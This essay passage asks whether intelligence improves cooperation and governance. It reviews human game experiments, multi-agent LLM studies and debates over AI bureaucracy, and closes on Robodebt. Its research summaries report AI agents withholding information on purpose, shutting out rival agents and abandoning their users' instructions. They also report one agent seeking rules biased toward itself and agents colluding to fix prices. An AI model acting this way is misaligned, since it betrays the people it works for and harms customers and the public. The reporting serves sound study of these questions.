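| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player who defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round, but if both then defect for the rest of the game, each earns 23 points less in every later round. The high-scoring and low-scoring sessions began with about the same amount of cooperation, but by the end, high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and low scorers about 40 percent.

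Lapses explain much of this gap. After a round in which both partners had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, although none of the strategies that Proto and colleagues identified among the players made defection the best move. Psychologists use the term goal neglect for such lapses, in which someone can state a rule but doesn't apply it. Each lapse gave the partner a reason to retaliate, so a small difference in reliability grew into a large difference in cooperation. High scorers were no more forgiving than low scorers and, if anything, punished defection more consistently.

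Intelligence mattered much less when breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. In a stag hunt, like the one with the two towns' bridge, both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so. In a game like the one about the two concerts, where partners prefer different outcomes but both want to match, the two groups earned about the same, though the high scorers were quicker to work out that they could take turns. In a fourth game, where partners could compromise on 48 points each or try to grab 52, the high scorers again did better.

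When the researchers shortened the prisoner's dilemma to an average of two rounds, the gap disappeared and both groups mostly defected, except in one unusual session. Cooperating until the partner defects, and then defecting for good, does better than always defecting if enough partners do the same and the rest always defect. The share needed is 16 percent in the longer game and 38 percent in the shorter one. The intelligent students therefore cooperated when it was likely to benefit them, not out of a general taste for cooperation. Once they were cooperating, they avoided disrupting it.

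In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose in both groups and the gap in their earnings narrowed, so the more intelligent players don't seem to have exploited the others. Cooperation was about 14 percent lower in sessions with only low scorers than in mixed ones. Proto and colleagues suggest that intelligent players teach their partners by responding consistently. That is encouraging if a superintelligence has to cooperate with ordinary people.

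However, the players in those sessions didn't know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. In a version of the concert game where the two outcomes were fairly equal, the more intelligent players also tried to force the outcome they preferred. A superintelligence could hardly hide its ability from the people it governed, and it might have good reason to expect mistakes from them. If it therefore stopped relying on their promises, it could lose agreements that would have worked.

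Older experiments fit the main result. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) reviewed repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance test. Universities with high scores also differ in many other ways, such as how rich their students are, so this comparison is weaker evidence than sorting individuals within one university. But the two methods have different weaknesses and agree on the direction of the effect.

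### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

In 2010 the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues asked whether some groups perform better than others whatever the task. They gave small groups a variety of tasks and analysed the results as psychologists analyse IQ tests. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' performance, compared with the usual 30 to 50 percent for individuals. Woolley's team called this factor collective intelligence and linked it to how evenly members took turns to speak, how well they read other people's emotions, and how many of them were women.

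If they are right, a committee of brilliant people could perform poorly. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson replied that the evidence was not yet strong enough to show that the factor exists, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended it in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined the available studies and found that the factor correlated at 0.26 with groups' performance on later tasks, but most of the studies hadn't checked whether the members' own intelligence explained the result. Woolley's circle had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every attempt by other researchers had failed at least in part.

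*High-performing teams* describes a later test that found no significant link between collective intelligence and any of the three proposed causes. It also cites earlier work in which members' average intelligence correlated with group performance at 0.31. By contrast, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed 1,356 groups and found support for a three-part model of memory, attention and reasoning. The dataset is much larger than those in the first studies, but Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't resolve the complaint about independent replication.

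The dispute matters less for the fourth premise than it may seem, because both measures leave most of the differences in group performance unexplained. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 percent of those differences, and one of 0.31 for about 10 percent. The groups in these studies also shared a goal, so their results are weak evidence of what intelligent people do when their interests conflict.

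### Reasoning models in a public goods game

AI agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can fill a whole group with copies of one model and then repeat the game with another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

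The game is a social dilemma because, if all seven agents share one pot, an agent that contributes a token gets back only 0.23 of a token, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Before contributing, agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. Counting a separate allowance for sanctions, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

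| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or fewer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

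People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, and o1-mini's stated reason was that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself produce cooperation.

The results for o3-mini complicate that pattern. It contributed more when it reasoned for longer, but its payoff still fell. With average contributions of 12.6 tokens and no sanctions, each agent would have ended a round with about 47.5 tokens, so the agents destroyed about 10 tokens each per round by punishing one another. People also punished a lot, but their contributions rose almost to the maximum. The figures for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run, so neither deserves much weight.

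The researchers also deliberately gave the agents no stated goal, to see how they would behave without one, and o1-mini seems to have taken maximising its own score as the goal. A government's AI would have a goal, and a well-meaning AI would care about the whole group. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these models assumed in 2025 than of what a capable system would do if instructed to help everyone.

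### When helping costs nothing

The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did have such a goal. The researchers told ten copies of a model to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole group. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could ask for any piece, and a public directory showed who had it. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. An agent therefore only had to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and hand in each finished task.

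A simple program that followed those three rules completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many, and the weaker o3-mini 50 percent. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. Besides handing in their work, the agents only had to answer requests when the system made them all, and only had to make requests when the system sent all the answers.

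| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents could do the work, since they reached 95 percent when the system shared the information for them, but they did badly when sharing was up to them. GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both the work and the sharing. Yadav and colleagues also read the private reasoning that agents produced before acting, and concluded that the weak results came largely from deliberate choices to withhold information.

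That explanation fits o3-mini less well. In normal play it answered about 95 percent of requests, but its performance collapsed when the system began to request everything automatically. It may have become less generous as the number of requests grew, or it may have been unable to keep up with them. Either way, a model that looks cooperative under a light load can fail under a heavy one, which would matter in a government office.

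Across eight models, general ability had a correlation of only 0.16 with performance. The data show no clear relationship in either direction, although the study's title suggests that capable models cooperate less. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from intelligence.

The failures were also fairly easy to reduce. Spelling out the three rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the work, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that had withheld information. Hiding how many tasks the other agents had completed made some models less competitive, but deprived others of useful information about the group's progress. A fix that helps one kind of agent may therefore do little for another, or make it perform worse.

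### How scarcity changes the result

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) made seven tiny language models compete for a limited resource, much as seven electric cars might compete for a few charging stations. In every round, each agent either tried for a place or held back, without knowing how many places there were. If too many tried, the system overloaded and the agents that had held back won the round. Johnson compared five populations, from the simplest, in which all the agents were alike and never learned, to the most elaborate, in which they used different models, adjusted to experience and formed groups with similar agents.

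The elaborate populations overloaded the system more often than the simplest one did when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when there were places for more than about 60 percent. Group formation reduced overload when places were very scarce, because it split one large herd into two smaller ones that tended to do opposite things. With only one place, though, the most elaborate population still overloaded the system about 92 percent of the time, even though some of its agents won 84 percent of their rounds.

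"Intelligence" in Johnson's title means variety, learning and sensing the group, which is very different from what would make a superintelligence superior. The simplest population also had a hidden advantage. Each of its agents tried for a place at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. For seven cars and two chargers, that probability is 2/7, which overloads the chargers in about 32 percent of rounds. The designer had already matched average demand to the number of places, while the other populations had to do so by prediction or trial and error. Johnson also cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which much larger models did worse than small ones in the same game. That test is more relevant to superintelligence, but the largest of its models are at least a year old.

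*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that scarcity had a similar effect on more recent models. Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of one home, and all four homes could draw on a shared reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own home supplied throughout the run. Together, the homes needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each night. Depending on the condition, the reserve could recharge by at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a day.

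The energy reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty, like a fish stock. In the scarcest condition, a reserve of 30 kilowatt-hours gained about 9.2 a day, but a reserve of 10 gained only about 5.1. Taking a little too much therefore made the next day's shortage worse.

All three models in the study, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much electricity as the homes needed. When it couldn't, all three drained it. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs left the reserve practically empty at some point. The agents protected their supply early in the run but lost it later, and more than 93 percent of the electricity the homes had to draw from the grid as a fallback came in the second half.

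They could have avoided this by giving up a little electricity. In the scarcest condition, the daily shortfall was about 1.8 kilowatt-hours, less than half a kilowatt-hour per home, out of the 10 that each used at night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner acting for all four homes would have preserved the reserve. Four purely selfish planners would also have preserved it if each had valued every round's supply at 95 percent of the previous round's. At 90 percent, they would have drained it, much as the AI agents did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. The agents may have planned too little, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or failed to coordinate, but the experiment doesn't show which.

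More reasoning cut the average shortfall in Google's runs by more than three-quarters but brought no improvement in the other two companies' runs. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see how much each of the others was taking, whereas two towns sharing a river would normally be able to do both.

### Hundreds of agents

A group of four can sometimes cooperate without formal rules. To study much larger groups, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies in ordinary language and then turn them into short programs. The programs could play each other without further calls to the models, which made it practical to test groups of up to 256. The researchers asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the individual first.

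They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Every so often, a user compared earnings with another and tended to copy the other's choice of model and attitude if it had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the population had produced these results, where 0 percent is the worst total the group could get and 100 percent the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
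| Averting a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Group size matters for two reasons. In the first game, the group doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what they put in when the group has four members, but only about 3 percent when it has 64. In small groups, cooperative agents also sometimes meet only each other, do very well and attract imitators. If half the users choose the cooperative attitude, the chance that a group is entirely cooperative is one in 16 for groups of four and about one in 18 quintillion for groups of 64.

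The same attitude also led different models to write different strategies. Google's model wrote relatively cooperative "selfish" strategies for the first game, so groups using them still did fairly well. Yet in the harvesting game, even its "collective" strategies got only half of the possible benefit in groups of 64. If a government told several companies' systems to serve the public, they might carry out the instruction in quite different ways.

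Willis and colleagues used smaller, cheaper models with little reasoning, and their agents could neither talk to nor recognise one another. The simulated users also copied whatever earned the most, without loyalty or conscience. But the experiment shows how a population can become selfish even when many of its members begin with good intentions. If each assistant reasoned better, its user would still get back the same share of a contribution.

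### Sharing facts and settling conflicts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains the best evidence so far for the premise. In August, the company tested groups of its Claude models, the most capable of which was Mythos 5. In one test, four agents had to discuss two options, such as job candidates or investments, and choose one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

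In a hypothetical case, four advisers are choosing a site for a school. They all know the northern site's two advantages. The southern site has four, but each adviser knows only one, which the others don't know. Every adviser therefore starts out preferring the north by two to one, although the full list favours the south by four to two. Human groups often get such problems wrong because they discuss what everybody already knows, and a member who knows something the others don't either never mentions it or gives way to the majority.

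Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time in 400 trials. Groups of the other models scored between 17 and 36 percent, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker models could judge the evidence but couldn't combine it through discussion. Even Mythos 5 lost about 15 percentage points when it had to pool facts through discussion, which is an argument for putting all the facts in one place where possible.

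In a related test, four scouts reported to one agent on things it couldn't see, such as the speed of different routes. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could detect this only by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. Anthropic points out that the two tests involve opposite risks. An agent that trusts everybody will believe the liar in this test, but one that trusts only the majority will ignore the colleague with the crucial fact in the other. A ruler would regularly face both risks.

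In the conflict test, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first, and they couldn't all follow their instructions. They quickly came to see each other as opponents and interfered with each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out, and some when all but one gave up. But the Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

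A truce wasn't always a good result for the people the agents worked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One agent had looked for rules that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language. Other groups asked a person to decide, which is what a government would usually want its officials to do if two ministers gave them incompatible orders.

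Anthropic also doesn't attribute the result to capability alone. Its most capable models often shut the others out before making peace, and could do so faster than weaker models. The company therefore treats prosociality, the tendency to take others' interests into account, as separate from other abilities. This seems right for the conflict test, but it fits the hidden-profile test less well, because the company reports that more intelligent models did better on it.

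### When copies think alike

The same research found that copies of one model often make the same choice. When 30 agents began work on a computer game together, 18 of them gave their first piece of work the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, but they still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

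When agents are very similar, a small mistake can become a general failure. In one test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. If a country's hospitals all used copies of one model to order medicine during a shortage, they might all place the same oversized order at the same time. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in practice, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It still expects them to resemble each other more than people do.

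Thinking alike can also make agents cooperate against everyone else. In groups of three to eight, agents with the same costs set prices for the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The agents coordinated with complete success, but customers paid more as a result.

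Agents have also avoided conflict by hardly working together. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game for 12 hours, older models made many conflicting changes that the group never adopted. Opus 4.8 and an early version of Mythos avoided this by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes adopted. Good coordination didn't make up for the agents' bad taste, and all the games were poor.

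Sharing work did help in a search for security flaws. A group of 45 agents with a common forum found 266 flaws and agents working separately found 21, but the group used about four times as much computing. About half of the group's finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Where both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group's agents specialised and built their own tools, and Anthropic predicts that working this way will eventually beat working separately.

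### Why the studies disagree

The experiments gave their agents different goals and different means of reaching them.

| Experiment | Goal in the instructions | Communication | Did more capable models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot with sanctions | None | None | Reasoning models mostly did worse |
| Free exchange of information | The group's revenue | Requests and replies | No clear pattern |
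| Energy reserve | Supply for the agent's own home | None | More reasoning helped one model of three |
| Hidden profile | The best choice for the group | Open discussion | Yes |
| Incompatible programming jobs | The agent's own job | Agents could leave messages | Broadly, but not consistently |

In a social dilemma, better reasoning can lead a self-interested agent to defect. In the hidden-profile test, no agent gains by withholding a fact, so better reasoning is much more likely to help. This difference between conflicts of interest and problems of information explains much of the disagreement. It also suggests that well-meaning superintelligences with the same aims would coordinate more easily than the public goods game implies, though systems that each served a different town might not.

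That explanation doesn't fit the exchange of free information, because the agents had a common goal and some still held information back. Training is a likely reason. Anthropic observes that agents work well when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear replies, but struggle with equals that have their own aims. Developers have mostly trained models to complete a job for one user. Training could make a model much better at such jobs without teaching it when to help another agent, or teach a later model to help without improving much else. Mythos 5 differs from the older Claude models in both training and ability, so its results can't show which of the two made its groups work better.

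Repetition and information about other players also matter. The Warwick students saw exactly what their partner had done and could respond in the next round. In the energy experiment, an agent saw only the state of the reserve, and in the study of hundreds of agents, each program saw only how many others had cooperated. Agents in these two studies therefore couldn't punish a particular cheat. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues showed that communities can preserve shared resources by monitoring their use and applying graduated penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite this work but deliberately left such arrangements out of their own experiment. They tested whether agents could manage without institutions, which is harder than what most governments attempt.

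A superintelligence in the same game might start by asking for a meter on every home. The AI agents in these studies mostly had to accept the rules they were given. They couldn't write enforceable contracts or inspect each other's code, so the experiments didn't test the methods that might give machines an advantage over people. The results also don't show a trend that could be extended to superintelligence. A forecast based on o3 would have been pessimistic and one based on Mythos 5 would be optimistic, but neither would be much of a guide to a system far more capable than both. Most of the groups also consisted of copies of one model, whereas rival governments would probably use systems with different training, which might be less prone to herd together but find it harder to understand each other.

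None of the AI experiments included people whom the agents had to govern. The closest comparison is the mixed sessions at Warwick, where able players cooperated successfully with less able ones. However, all the players were university students, and either partner could retaliate. In the programming contests, no user was there to object when the losing agents stopped following their instructions.

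## From decisions to working institutions

An AI agent in those experiments could carry out its own decision to share a fact, but a government relies on many people to carry out its decisions. Suppose a minister decides that families who lose their homes in a flood should get an emergency payment within three days. A department drafts the rules, regional managers find the staff, and a clerk asks a woman for proof of address that she lost in the flood. The fifth premise is that officials, courts, machines and citizens would carry out a superintelligence's decisions. Some writers expect advanced AI to make this much easier by doing most of the officials' work.

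### The case for an AI bureaucracy

Herbert Simon, a political scientist, economist and founder of AI research, explained many of bureaucracy's habits by what he called bounded rationality. An official can compare only a few options, remembers only some of the facts and has little time for each decision. So people "satisfice", Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. A housing officer with 200 families on her list and one empty flat offers it to the first family it suits, rather than working out the best match for every flat that might come free this year. Simon thought large organisations exist partly to get around these limits, by dividing big problems into pieces that one person can handle.

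*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI with general abilities could remove much of the problem. It describes two designs. In one, an agency becomes a single system that copies itself as work comes in and shares information among the copies. The other keeps the separate offices and written rules that the sociologist Max Weber described a century ago, but puts an AI agent in each post. These agents would work faster than clerks, handle complicated law better, and treat similar cases alike regardless of the day or time. The argument assumes only systems about as good as the top tenth of skilled adults, a standard that a superintelligence should easily meet.

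Their best example is American tax enforcement. The tax authority audits an unusually large share of the low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, and Black single mothers suffer most from this. This is partly because the authority's old rule-based software can process these workers' simple returns but not the complicated returns of rich people. A more capable system could overlook trivial discrepancies in the workers' returns and read the complicated ones. More intelligence should help here because the unfairness comes from a shortage of skilled attention.

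Even with more attention, a superintelligence would still have limits, though much wider ones, because decisions affect one another. Forty decisions form 780 pairs that might conflict, and 40,000 form about 800 million. In most pairs the two decisions are unrelated, but the system still has to find the pairs where they aren't.

Bullock and colleagues concede several risks. People may be unable to tell how the system reached a decision, it may pursue goals that don't match its agency's, and control may end up with very few people. If many agencies share a model, it could also repeat the same harmful decision in all of them.

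Enforcement can also be too thorough. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The law forbids this, but police officers usually ignore it when it does no harm. Once software made every rolling stop visible, regulators demanded a level of obedience that Bullock and colleagues think people would find draconian. They add that this may push legislators to fix laws that only work because nobody enforces them fully. A well-meaning AI ruler could fix such laws itself, provided it noticed that the leniency had been useful.

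### Orders that change on the way down

Dean Ball describes a related weakness of large organisations in *Where We Are Headed* (2025). A chief executive's order loses some of its meaning at each layer of management, because one manager misunderstands it, another dislikes it and does the minimum, and a third obeys it so literally that it fails. If each of five layers passed on 90 percent of the meaning, 59 percent would reach the bottom. With AI agents that each passed on 99 percent, the figure would be 95 percent. Ball expects the problem to disappear for many business processes and to shrink for many others.

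He isn't sure that this would make organisations better. He thinks they would become more top-heavy and perhaps more variable, since more would depend on whoever gives the orders. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) raises the related but darker possibility that a strong bureaucracy may let a new government with evil aims change a country's course quickly. If we assume that the superintelligence at the top is benevolent, that danger disappears, but the organisation would also carry out its honest mistakes without resistance.

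Some of the distortion is useful. The clerk in the sports hall may break the rules and accept a neighbour's word in place of a document because she can see what the minister would have wanted. An AI agent in her post could do the same if it were intelligent enough and had permission. But then it wouldn't be passing on orders exactly, and the centre would have to trust its judgement. An AI bureaucracy, like a human one, would have to choose how much discretion to give its agents, though it could probably give more if they were reliable.

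In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell contrasts reformers who want officials to obey those at the top more closely with reformers who want to free officials from piles of mandates so that they can respond to obvious needs. Both groups talk about effective government and like AI. The same AI tool might help either group, but a minister who bought it would still have to decide which goal to use it for.

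### Coordination without orders

In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose estimate of the computation a Soviet plan would need came up earlier, reply to Bullock and colleagues. They think it is wrong to see a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out orders. Much of their argument comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote in 1965 that central coordination may be only a small part of all coordination. The rest is mutual adjustment, in which people change their plans in response to each other without anyone above them arranging it. For example, a water company hears that the council will resurface a street in May, so it replaces the pipes in April.

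Lindblom's point counts against an AI that tries to decide everything centrally, but less against a bureaucracy of AI agents, because agents can adjust to each other too. Bullock and colleagues hope that AI will make bargaining between agencies easier. The experiments on groups of agents suggest that this is possible but not automatic, since some models reached a truce when given incompatible jobs, while others withheld information from other agents that needed it.

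Farrell and Shalizi agree that language models could help here. American military branches use different words for the same things and the same words for different things, and the Department of Defense has a programme to agree on definitions. A model can translate between the branches immediately. It can also combine papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and national data in Washington, which partly answers Hayek's worry about scattered knowledge. But Farrell and Shalizi warn that a smooth translation may hide a real difference in meaning. If two branches mean different things by "secure the bridge", it is better for them to argue about the term beforehand than to discover the difference during an operation.

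### What a simplified picture leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi call any simplified picture of a complex reality a coarse-graining. Examples include a price, a census category and a model's summary of a thousand letters. Large institutions can't work without coarse-grainings, because nobody at the centre could deal with every citizen in full detail. But a coarse-graining always leaves something out, and what it leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer.

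One example comes from Chicago's grain trade. In the nineteenth century, traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting every sack. If first-grade wheat needs a quality score of 60, a farmer whose wheat scores 58 gets the second-grade price. The owner of the grain elevator, where farmers deliver their wheat, can then mix that wheat with an equal amount that scores 62 and sell it all as first grade. The farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how such a technical system was cheating them.

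A superintelligence could use far finer categories. It might price each load of wheat by its exact quality, which would end this particular trick. But finer categories take more work to measure and check, and somebody has to decide which qualities matter. They would also be harder for citizens to challenge. A farmer can argue about a line at 60, but if a neural network has sorted people by a pattern that corresponds to no human concept, the people it harms may not be able to describe what happened to them. This is partly a problem with present models, whose workings are obscure even to their makers. A system that could explain itself in plain language would ease it, but its categories would still have to leave things out.

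### Goals that share no scale

Farrell and Shalizi's most basic objection is that public agencies have to pursue goals that nobody can measure in the same units. Simon and two co-authors used two cases to show that an agency's goals rarely form a single chain of ends and means. During the Depression, the American agency in charge of public works had to help the unemployed immediately and also stimulate the economy. Manual jobs such as digging could help the unemployed soonest, but a dam that would bring more business to the region might take two years to plan. During the Second World War, the board in charge of production had to divide materials between the army and civilians.

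Somebody has to decide what relief and dam-building are each worth before a computer can find the best mix of the two, just as with the workshop's towels and nappies. As the computer scientist Ben Recht puts it, "you can't optimize a trade-off". The problem is similar to choosing weights for different citizens' welfare, but it arises within a single office, in thousands of small decisions that no election settles.

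The objection would still apply to a far more capable AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would choose badly. Human officials have no common scale either, and they muddle through, some much better than others. A superintelligence could satisfice too, and it might be extremely good at finding a third option that serves both goals fairly well, such as starting on the dam's access road this week. But it couldn't honestly present the result as the one correct answer. Farrell and Shalizi also say that current language models can't reliably make such trade-offs, and that nobody has a general way to measure whether they are improving. That is a fair complaint about current models, though the lack of a measure makes it just as hard to show that human committees do better.

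### Officials who manage the measurements

A central government that can't see what its officials are doing often judges them by statistics. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of China, where the leadership has rewarded provincial officials for economic growth and the officials have learned to inflate the figures. In the worst case, under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

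AI might help the central government judge a province by all its documents rather than by a single growth figure. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to game this more sophisticated measure too, as Goodhart's law would predict. An official whose career depends on an AI's report can tell his staff to write documents that will produce a favourable one. If the government uses a model as an authority on what its strategy means, an official can also try different wordings until the model's output supports what he already wanted to do.

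How much of the objection would survive depends on who does the work. An AI agent in the official's post would have no career to protect, so replacing officials should reduce this kind of deception, if the agents really share the centre's aims. But contractors, landlords and taxpayers would still have reasons to deceive the government, and they would have AI systems of their own to help them. A superintelligence would catch many lies that human inspectors miss. It could also rely on measurements that are hard to fake, such as the weight of grain in a barn, but it would still need a person or machine at the barn to take them.

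### Unusual cases

The third objection is that statistical systems do badly on rare cases. Developers train a model to perform well on average, which can mean giving up accuracy on unusual cases to gain accuracy on common ones. A good official who meets a strange case stops and asks what the rule was for, whereas a model may force the case into a familiar category and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

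| Who decides | Errors on common claims | Errors on unusual claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials (95% right on common claims, 90% on unusual ones) | 49,500 | 1,000 | 50,500 |
| A model (99% and 80%) | 9,900 | 2,000 | 11,900 |
| A better model (99.9% and 95%) | 990 | 500 | 1,490 |

The first model makes less than a quarter as many mistakes as the officials overall, but twice as many on unusual claims. A minister who looked only at the total would miss this, and people with unusual lives would suffer the extra mistakes. The better model makes fewer mistakes than the officials both overall and on unusual claims. Farrell and Shalizi are right that any given model trades one kind of accuracy against another, but a later model can still be better at everything.

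They think the weakness would persist in any AI that descends from today's technology. That is hard to accept for a superintelligence without more argument. Noticing that a case is strange is a cognitive task, and a system that was worse at it than an ordinary clerk would barely fit the definition of superintelligence. Researchers are also working on ways to show when a model's answers are uncertain. One method, conformal prediction, gives every answer consistent with past cases instead of a single best guess. A narrow range suggests that the case is familiar to the model, and when the range is wide, the office should send the claim to somebody who can investigate. Because the method depends on past cases, it offers less protection when the world changes.

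This objection is therefore mainly about present models. The other two are partly about people, and they would weaken more slowly as machines became more intelligent.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Critics of automated government often cite two disasters. The first, Robodebt, was an Australian scheme that tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered much longer periods. The scheme spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

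A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income while claiming. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits. If she couldn't find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government could bill her for a debt she didn't owe.

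The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them were already desperate. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 called it "crude and cruel" and heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The Dutch affair worked differently. The Netherlands paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to them. For years the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that parents who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution lost the whole benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €300 might have to return all €10,000. The authority also used a statistical model to choose which applications officials should examine, and the model counted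 the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that the officials who examined these applications weren't told why the model had picked them. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

Neither case is much evidence about whether a superintelligence would decide well. Robodebt's central calculation was a single division, and a bright teenager could have explained what was wrong with it. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts calculated in this way. The Dutch model learned from data, but it was used only to select people for checks. People had adopted the all-or-nothing rule, and the courts upheld it for years. A superintelligence with good intentions would surely have seen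 both problems.

The cases are better evidence of what happens when a bad decision is automated. Before Robodebt, Australian officials investigated about 20,000 possible overpayments a year, and at its height the scheme began about 20,000 a week. If 30 percent of the cases were wrong and nobody noticed for four weeks, the old process would have harmed about 460 people and the new one 24,000. The old shortage of staff had unintentionally limited the damage. A superintelligence would make far fewer bad rules, but it would apply them at least as fast as Robodebt did.

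### What governments have got from AI so far

The language models that governments now use are far more capable than Robodebt, but the measured results are mostly modest. The UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months in late 2024. It reported in 2025 that they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a working day. The civil servants estimated the time saved themselves, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

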